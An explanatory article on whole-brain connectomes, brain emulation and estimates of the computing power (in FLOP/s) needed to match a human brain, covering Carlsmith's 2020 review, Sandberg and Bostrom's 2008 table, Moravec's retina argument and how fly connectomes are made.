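# Whole-Brain Wiring Diagrams and the Computing Power Needed to Match a Human Brain

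## Wiring diagrams, brain emulation and measures of computing power

A connectome is a map of every neuron in all or part of a nervous system, and of the synapses through which those neurons signal to one another. Biologists published the first connectome in 1986, for a worm a millimetre long. Complete maps now exist for the brain of the adult fruit fly, and a programmer can load one into a computer, add a simple rule for how neurons behave, and run it as a simulation. These maps provide new evidence about how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. Estimates made over several decades differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

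### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that typically receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along a longer fibre called an axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, which produces a voltage. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, each a single contact with another cell. There it can trigger the release of neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron.

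Most models represent the size of that effect as a single number per synapse, called its weight. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think these lasting changes, called plasticity, underlie learning and memory. Brain cells also signal by other routes. In neuromodulation, neurons release chemicals that act more slowly, often well beyond the synapse, and change how whole groups of cells respond. Some cells exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may also take part in signalling.

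A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reviewed the brain's computing requirements for the funder Open Philanthropy. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts the average firing rate in the human brain at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, lower than in many earlier estimates, and the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives how many times per second a spike reaches a synapse. Processing those events usually accounts for most of the computation in a brain simulation.

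To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, image each section with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from one section to the next. Software now does much of the tracing, and people correct its errors. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000, a mouse's about 70 million and a human's about 86 billion. Two neurons often share several synapses, so it helps to count connections as well as synapses. A connection is an ordered pair of neurons joined by at least one synapse. The two counts can differ several-fold for the same brain.

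Electron microscopy shows the shape of cells well, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that the images contain little information about which neurotransmitter a cell uses, which receptors sit at a synapse or which ion channels line the membrane. Those properties determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, so a modeller has to measure them separately, infer them or assume them.

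One common assumption is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It represents a neuron by a single voltage u, which sums incoming current I, leaks back towards a resting level, and resets after crossing a threshold:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I

Here τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away and R is the membrane's resistance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the membrane's sodium and potassium channels, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A modeller can also divide each neuron into compartments, segments with their own voltages, so that signals can differ between branches, but the calculation must then be repeated for every compartment. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a faithful model needs, which is the main reason estimates of the required hardware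 vary so widely.

### FLOP/s, memory and bandwidth

The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One such operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. "FLOP" alone refers to a total number of operations. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming graphics card, reaches about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A person doing one operation a second would need about 2.6 million years to do what the card does in one second. The El Capitan supercomputer reaches about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

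Fast arithmetic doesn't help if the machine cannot hold the numbers or fetch them in time. Memory capacity is the amount of data it can hold, which is 24 gigabytes on the gaming card. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. On this card it is about 10^12 bytes per second, enough to read the entire memory about 40 times a second. Brain simulations typically update all their neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per simulated second. A model that filled the card's memory and used all of it at each step would therefore run about 240 times slower than real time (one simulated second per second), even if the arithmetic took no time. Programmers can reduce this slowdown by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives.

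A computer can be fast enough to simulate a brain but have too little memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse brain would need around 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can supply that speed but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory. Supercomputer speed has also grown faster than memory. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only about 540 times the memory.

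In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) sets this problem aside and assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy. A brain estimate in FLOP/s is therefore not enough to determine what hardware to buy. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons estimates that one digital neuron with its synapses takes 1 to 100 kilobytes and 1 to 10 million operations per second, comparable to dragging a small emoji across a presentation slide.

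### Emulation and simulation

The field's central distinction, between simulation and emulation, comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, the brain's state x changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the brain produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, once each model state is paired with a brain state. Brains are probably chaotic, so small initial differences would grow and no model could track a real brain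 indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors need only stay below the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely generate a plausible but invented answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

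Much depends on the chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that between the atom and the whole brain there is a level below which the details stop mattering, much as one can predict a computer's behaviour from its logic operations without tracking the currents in its circuits. If no such level exists, they argue, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected the level to lie between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside the cells.

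A connectome alone falls well short of that. Schons proposes a less demanding standard for a faithful emulation, with seven components: a verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, growth and pruning of connections, neurons with several compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulation, millisecond timing and a virtual body. A connectome supplies the wiring diagram and some of the information on cell types. Neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely than Sandberg and Bostrom do, to mean any computer model of neural tissue, whether or not its internal steps match the original. This looser sense fits the models people build from connectomes, which copy only part of a brain's causal structure.

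### Storing, running and finding a brain model

"The computing power of the brain" can mean the storage needed to hold a brain's state (in bytes), the rate of computation needed to run it (in FLOP/s), or the total computation needed to find the right model (in FLOP). These can vary quite independently. In Sandberg and Bostrom's tables, going from a model of spiking neurons to one of the electrical state of every compartment raises the storage by a quarter and the computing rate by a factor of 10,000.

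Even the amount of storage needed depends on what is counted. The microscope images for a mouse connectome would fill about an exabyte (10^18 bytes), roughly a million times the working memory of the mouse model described above.

Finding a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A connectome can replace part of this search because evolution and the animal's experience have already shaped the wiring. But researchers still have to fit whatever the connectome leaves out to recordings of live neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure for the computation this requires, because it varies too much with the model, the data and the fitting method.

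### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "individual brain emulation" for a model that behaves more like one particular brain than like any other and retains most of its memories and skills. Their "species generic" emulation needs only the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Carlsmith's target is looser still: a machine that matches a brain's abilities but need not resemble a brain inside. One of his sample tasks is to read a randomly selected paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week, write a review as good as an average referee's.

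Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge across a river when the only other known bridge there contains 100,000 bricks. That bridge shows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, a working emulation of a human brain would prove that its hardware was sufficient for human abilities, but not that it was necessary. Conversely, if a machine matched those abilities by unrelated means, we would learn almost nothing about how much computing power it takes to emulate a person's brain.

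It is easy to confuse emulating a brain with matching its abilities, as an argument about the gaming card shows. The researcher Steven Byrnes concludes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that such a card will probably be enough for AI of human ability running at human speed. A commenter on the post objected that a model with 10^14 synapses would have to fetch about 10^14 bytes per second from memory, a hundred times what the card can deliver. Byrnes answered a similar objection by saying that a chip doesn't have to copy the brain neuron by neuron, since a programmer may find another way to do the same job. The commenter's objection looks right for an emulation, but it applies to a machine that just has to match human abilities only if the brain's way of computing is hard to improve on, which nobody has shown.

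### Why the hardware threshold matters

The human-equivalent hardware threshold is the amount of computing hardware that would be enough, with the right software, to match a human brain. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made it famous by forecasting when available computers would reach it. The standard objection to such forecasts is that hardware does nothing without software, which both of them recognised and tried to answer. Open Philanthropy wanted the figure to help its researcher Ajeya Cotra estimate when it would become feasible to train various AI systems, because the computing power needed to train a system depends in part on the computing power needed to run it.

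Proposals for controlling AI also use hardware figures. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe a compute threshold as the amount of computing above which a violation of an international AI agreement becomes possible. Some proposals limit total computation. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block training runs beyond a critical size. Other proposals limit hardware or its speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits including 10^27 FLOP in total, 10^20 FLOP/s, and 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s.

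Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and unlikely that more than 10^21 is needed. If 10^15 is enough, a single H100 has the necessary arithmetic speed, and both the 16-chip limit and the 10^20 FLOP/s limit are above the human level. If 10^21 is needed, both limits are too low to match the brain. A limit above the human level may still be sensible, since one machine as able as one person is not in itself a catastrophe, but a regulator would want to know whether the limit is above or below that level.

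Zanichelli and colleagues trace this wide range back to Sandberg and Bostrom, whose figures for a human brain run from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s depending on the level of detail. A fly's complete map might help narrow the range, because it replaces guesses about a brain's wiring with counts. Researchers can also connect crude model neurons exactly as in the animal and check whether they respond as the animal's own neurons do. If they do, that would weaken the case for the kinds of model that need the most computing power, at least for the behaviour tested. But a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and the map contains little chemical information and records a single moment in tissue that changes throughout life. The worm's history is another reason for caution. Its map dates from 1986, yet Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves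 like the real one across a wide range of contexts.

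## Theoretical estimates of the brain's computing power

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power from other quantities because nobody can measure it directly. One approach is to count the brain's parts and multiply by the computing power needed to model each one. Another is to find a task that both brains and computers do, work out how much computing power the computer needs for it, and scale that up to the whole brain. The estimates range from 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s.

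### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had already written robot vision software that does similar work. As Moravec explains in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), the retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain along a million fibres. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, and in particular about differences in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second:

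1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach the required power in the 2020s. Instructions are not quite the same as FLOP. Sandberg and Bostrom compared many computers' ratings in both units and found that the ratings rise together, but the ratio between them varies at least a hundredfold.

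Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepts that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons. It is therefore an estimate of the computing power needed to match what a brain can do, and would be far too low for copying a particular brain cell by cell.

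The calculation has two weak points. First, retinas do more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that they also anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, adapt to different lighting and suppress vision during rapid eye movements. Second, the result depends on how one scales from the retina to the brain. Moravec compared sizes, while a version quoted in the Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* compares weights. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 grams of circuitry, but it has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Carlsmith gets factors from 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which turns Moravec's 10^14 into a range of 10^12 to 10^15.

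Newer models of the retina need far more computing power. Researchers have trained deep neural networks (programs made of many layers of simple artificial neurons) to predict when the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that modelling a whole retina this way would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and that the same scaling factors would give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. These networks predict responses to natural images better than various other models. But nobody has shown that they need to be so large, and Carlsmith is very unsure how the computation they require would grow with the size of the image and the number of cells. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so even a perfect figure for the retina might not scale to the whole brain.

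### The 2008 table of costs by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a human brain, without trying to choose a single figure. For most levels, they estimated the computing power needed by multiplying the number of items to update by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. They gave no totals for the two coarsest levels, which represent whole brain regions or functions, or for the finest, which would include quantum interactions. Their other estimates are as follows.

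| Level | What the model tracks | Items to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 links | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each compartment | 10^16 variables | 10^3 per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
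| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Later writers quote different parts of this table. The range 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s covers levels 4 to 6, where most participants at the 2007 workshop expected the answer to lie. The range 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s covers levels 3 to 9. Each row gives the computing power needed for a different model, so neither range is a margin of error on a single quantity. If a level 4 model turned out to be good enough, the level 9 figure would be irrelevant.

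John Fiala, the workshop participant who proposed the original list of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to one individual's brain would take at least level 4. He thought capturing everything that ion channels, chemical signals inside cells and random variation at synapses contribute to the brain's computation would probably take level 6 or finer. Two participants suggested that the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, until researchers learned what they could leave out.

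Carlsmith noticed that the table's level 4 total does not match its inputs. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 FLOP and 1,000 updates per second gives 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed figure. An appendix to the roadmap contains a larger error. It estimates that running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in 10^4 compartments for each of 10^11 neurons would take 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, using 1,200 FLOP per compartment. But 1,200 FLOP covers only one millisecond of simulated time, so a full second would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Such errors matter more for judging whether a particular machine is big enough than for Sandberg and Bostrom's purpose, which was to forecast when the hardware would become affordable. They estimated that, at the rate computers were improving, a tenfold increase in the computing power required would delay that date by only about five years.

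### Carlsmith's count of spikes

Carlsmith's 2020 review covers four methods of estimation, and he puts most weight on the one he calls the mechanistic method. It consists of estimating the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. To decide what to leave out, he reasons that a process inside a cell can affect those abilities only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He then divides the cost into three parts:

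Total FLOP/s = standard signalling between neurons + learning + other kinds of signalling

Standard signalling includes the effect of each spike when it reaches a synapse, and each neuron's "decision" whether to fire. For the synapses, the calculation is:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Some earlier estimates used 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith bases his lower rate mainly on the brain's energy supply. Spikes take a lot of energy, and a 2003 analysis by Lennie put the average rate in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 per second. By Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may be misleading because electrodes tend to pick up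 the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that experimenters could overlook them. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted still used rates of 1 to 10 spikes per second. A rate of 10 would raise the top of his range to 10^18.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which a spike adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, their channels open and close over several milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to model this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for mechanisms he may have missed.

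Simulating the brain's neurons takes about as much computation as simulating its synapses. There are at least 1,000 synapses for each neuron, but a synapse receives a spike only every one to ten seconds, while a model usually has to update each neuron's voltage at least every few milliseconds. The simplest artificial neurons, updated every 10 milliseconds, would take 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, with one compartment per neuron, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than necessary and uses it as his upper figure.

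Dendrites are the largest uncertainty in this part of the estimate. If each branch processes its own inputs before passing a result to the cell body, a model with a single voltage omits that processing. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that including the branches should add little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and deciding whether to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP rule, and the cell body then combines the ten results, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branch points than inputs, so including the branches can multiply the total by at most about 11.

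This argument works best when the model processes every input at every step. If it processes synapses only when spikes arrive, there is much less synaptic computation to compare with. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike per second, gets one spike per millisecond on average. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would then account for most of the computation, and Carlsmith says this could raise his estimate a hundredfold.

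Some direct evidence also supports a high estimate. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Carlsmith calculates that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for a brain. A far smaller network was enough when the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which suggests that these receptors caused most of the difficulty. But the network was imitating another model, not a living cell, and the researchers thought a smaller one might do. The result also doesn't show that a neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may take one.

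For learning, Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike. The simplest theories, in which a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on either side of it, need perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Training an artificial network by the usual method roughly doubles the computation needed to run it. Some changes in the brain are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Rare events like these add little to the average computation per second, even if modelling each one takes a lot. However, a model might have to track the chemistry leading up to them continuously. Carlsmith regards learning as one of the least certain parts of his estimate.

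He adds no computing power for other kinds of signalling, such as neuromodulation and signals from glia. He reasons that they are mostly slower than spikes, less precisely targeted or less frequent, and so should need little, though he doesn't claim they are unimportant. One review he cites suggests that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of a neuropeptide, one of the brain's slower chemical signals.

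### Why the 2008 figure is higher

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for a spiking network is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, although both calculations describe much the same kind of model. Their estimate is higher mainly because they assume more frequent synapse updates.

Suppose a synapse receives one spike per second. A program that updates the synapse every millisecond does 1,000 updates per second, while one that updates it only when a spike arrives does one. With the roadmap's figure of 10^15 synapses and 10 FLOP per update, the first program needs 10^19 FLOP/s and the second needs 10^16. At 0.1 spikes per second, the second needs only 10^15. The choice of updating rule alone can therefore change the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even if the assumed anatomy is the same.

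A program can save computation by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, but whether this is accurate depends on what happens at the synapse between spikes. In simple models, the weight stays the same and the synapse has no effect until the next spike, so skipping the steps in between doesn't change the result. If something at the synapse decays at a known rate, the program can calculate the whole change when the next spike arrives. But if the synapse's chemistry keeps interacting with the rest of the cell in ways that affect later signals, the program may have to update the synapse continuously. At one FLOP per millisecond for each synapse, that would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and more if the updates required more complicated calculations.

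Programmers already use a mixed approach. Carlsmith cites a 2009 simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updated neurons at regular intervals and synapses only when spikes arrived. Updating the neurons at every interval limits the reduction in computation. At 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, 10^11 neurons need about 10^15 FLOP/s, even without counting the synapses. Getting well below that would require simpler neurons, longer time steps, or collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculating all its spikes for that period at once. Paul Christiano, another Open Philanthropy adviser, suggested the last method to Carlsmith.

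### How the spike count could mislead

Carlsmith considers several reasons 10^13 to 10^17 could be too low. Some neurons, such as those in an owl's hearing system, can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds, and modelling them directly would need much shorter time steps. Synapses may also contain molecular machinery for learning that takes more than 100 FLOP per spike to reproduce. Evolution has had a long time to exploit any physical process that makes a brain more effective, including processes that digital computers handle badly.

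He finds the reasons for a lower figure more persuasive. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may use many of them to represent something a computer could store as one number. One study he cites found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. If that holds widely, a program might be able to replace large groups of neurons with something much simpler.

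Applying the same method to a computer chip shows how large the error could be. Nvidia's V100, a chip for AI work, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip's actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Neurons are not transistors, and nobody knows whether estimates for the brain need a similar correction. But the example shows that counting parts can greatly overstate the computing power needed to do a machine's job. It is less relevant to emulation, which aims to reproduce the parts.

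### Programs that do part of the brain's job

Carlsmith calls the approach Moravec used the functional method, and he also applies it to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so running the network at that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The estimate for a whole brain is then:

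Brain FLOP/s = (10^10 × extra cost of reaching human-level recognition) ÷ (share of the brain doing this job)

In his middle case, Carlsmith assumes that human-level recognition takes 100 times as much computation as the existing network and uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This implies 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His low case gives 10^13 to 10^14, and his high case gives 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

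Carlsmith describes these inputs as "very made-up". The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and nobody knows how much of it is working on recognition at any moment. The networks he considered failed on images that people found easy. He concludes only that his spike-based range is probably not far too low. To get an answer well above 10^17, one would have to assume that the network does only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of the primary visual cortex.

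Eric Drexler made similar comparisons in 2019, using systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough. Such comparisons don't require knowing which biological details matter, but they work only for abilities computers already have, and they depend on a guess about how much of the brain each ability uses.

### Limits from energy and communication

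A third method uses Landauer's principle, according to which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, or about 10^21 if each erased eight.

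This limit applies to erasing bits, and in theory a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any. If the brain did that, a conventional computer might need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match it, so the limit is not firm. Several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain is nowhere near that efficient, and that the number of bits it could erase far exceeds the number of FLOP needed to replace it. He finds their arguments plausible, especially those about how much energy the brain's components waste. These arguments, rather than Landauer's principle itself, support the limit.

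The fourth method estimates the brain's computing power from its internal communication, assuming that the brain balances calculating against moving data much as a computer does. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps per second. It found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Using a different comparison, Christiano found that the brain's capacity for communication was no better than that of a V100, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

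Carlsmith did not check either estimate. The AI Impacts figure is also less independent of his own than it appears, because both use the same number of synapses and similar firing rates. It effectively replaces his 1 to 100 FLOP per spike with 500 to 600, a number that comes from supercomputer design rather than biology.

### Carlsmith's conclusions

Combining these methods, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal judgements, and they allow for a requirement thousands or even a million times higher than 10^15. The 10^21 figure is close to both the energy limit and the total from the seven-layer model of a neuron. If more than that were needed, the energy arguments would be wrong and most of the simpler models would be leaving out something important.

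Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts, but says they were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates, which may have affected his result. He also points out that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary, because proving necessity would mean ruling out every program that might do the same job on a less powerful computer.

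Many of the 2007 workshop's participants expected emulation to need a level of detail that requires 10^22 FLOP/s or more. This may be compatible with Carlsmith's lower figures, because a faithful copy of the brain might need 10^22 FLOP/s even if a different design could do the same work with 10^15.

### Does the brain compute in FLOP?

A common objection is that all these estimates treat the brain like a digital computer. Neurons don't multiply floating-point numbers, and the brain has no central clock. It works in parallel with continuously varying quantities, and its parts behave partly at random.

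Carlsmith replies that his estimates require only that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same tasks as the brain, not that the brain does anything like a FLOP. He changes his bridge comparison so that the existing bridge is made of steel. We can ask how many bricks it would take to carry the same traffic, even though it makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. For the same reason, he avoids calling any figure the brain's unique "equivalent" in FLOP/s.

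The reply answers the claim that the question is meaningless, but the number could still be very large, because some operations are simple in a physical medium but take much more work in digital arithmetic. For example, two electrical currents add when their wires meet, while a digital chip needs a circuit of many transistors to add two numbers. If the brain gets much of its power from effects like this, and there is no digital shortcut for them, a computer could need far more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also assumes, without defending it, that a conventional computer can in principle do whatever cognitive tasks the brain does. Anyone who rejects that assumption will not accept any figure in FLOP/s.

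### Which inputs anatomy can settle

A detailed map of a brain could replace some of the numbers in these calculations with counts. It would leave others untouched.

| Input | Values in the estimates | Could anatomy settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | About 10^11 | Yes; cell counts already give 86 billion, give or take 8 billion |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | Yes |
| Ratio of brain to retina | 10^3 to 10^6 | Partly; anatomists can measure size, neurons and synapses, but not which ratio is the right one to use |
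| Number of compartments | 10^15 | Partly; a map shows the branches, but not which need separate voltages |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1, or up to 100 in older work | No; this takes recordings or measurements of energy use |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 100 | No |
| Time between updates | 0.1 to 10 milliseconds in most models | No |
| Cost of learning | Up to 100 FLOP per spike | No; a map shows one moment |
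| Level of detail needed | 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s | No; this takes tests of models against living brains |

Carlsmith's estimate for synapses ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. Uncertainty about the number of synapses contributes a factor of 10, uncertainty about the firing rate another 10, and uncertainty about the FLOP per spike 100. An exact synapse count would therefore narrow the range to a factor of 1,000.

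The synapses in a human brain are hard to count. They are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and they begin to break down shortly after death. In a small animal, researchers can preserve the whole brain quickly and count every synapse they can identify.

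## What the maps of whole brains contain

Researchers have mapped the brains of a worm, a fly larva and three adult fruit flies. The neuron counts in these maps are fairly reliable, but the synapse counts depend on how the researchers made the map and what they chose to include. For the male fly, the same images give synapse counts of 46 million, 125 million or 312 million, depending on what one counts.

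### How researchers make a connectome

The first step is to remove the brain and preserve it with chemicals. Removing it undamaged is hard. Researchers dissected hundreds of male flies to obtain the specimen mapped in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025).

The next step is imaging. FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton and Cambridge, used pictures of a female fly's brain that another laboratory had cut into about 7,000 slices, each 40 nanometres thick. The images came to more than 100 terabytes, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, a news release from UKRI, Britain's public research funder. The male fly's mappers instead cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each, shaved off an extremely thin layer and scanned again, according to UKRI's *World-first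 map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres on a side. FlyWire's images are sharper within a slice, at 4 nanometres per pixel, but five times coarser from one slice to the next.

Software then lines up the images and works out which parts belong to the same cell. For the male fly, the team used Google's flood-filling networks. These start at a single pixel and find all the others in the same object, as Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe in *A connectomics milestone*. FlyWire used an older method that needs less computing and looks for the boundaries between cells. Both methods sometimes join two neurons together or break one into pieces.

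People have to find and fix these mistakes, a step called proofreading. FlyWire's proofreaders included scientists, paid staff and volunteers, some of them recruited from the best players of Eyewire, an online game about tracing neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the work took 33 person-years. Proofreading the male fly took 44. At 2,000 working hours a year, both come to about half an hour per neuron. To check the quality, the FlyWire team proofread 826 neurons again. The original versions scored 99.2% against the corrected ones, measured by volume.

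Other programs mark the synapses. About 82% of the synaptic contacts marked by the program used on the male fly's images were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones. Software can also use the look of a neuron's synapses to predict which neurotransmitter it releases, although the images don't show the chemical directly. FlyWire's program chooses among six neurotransmitters. The researchers assume that each neuron releases only one, although some fly neurons are known to release more.

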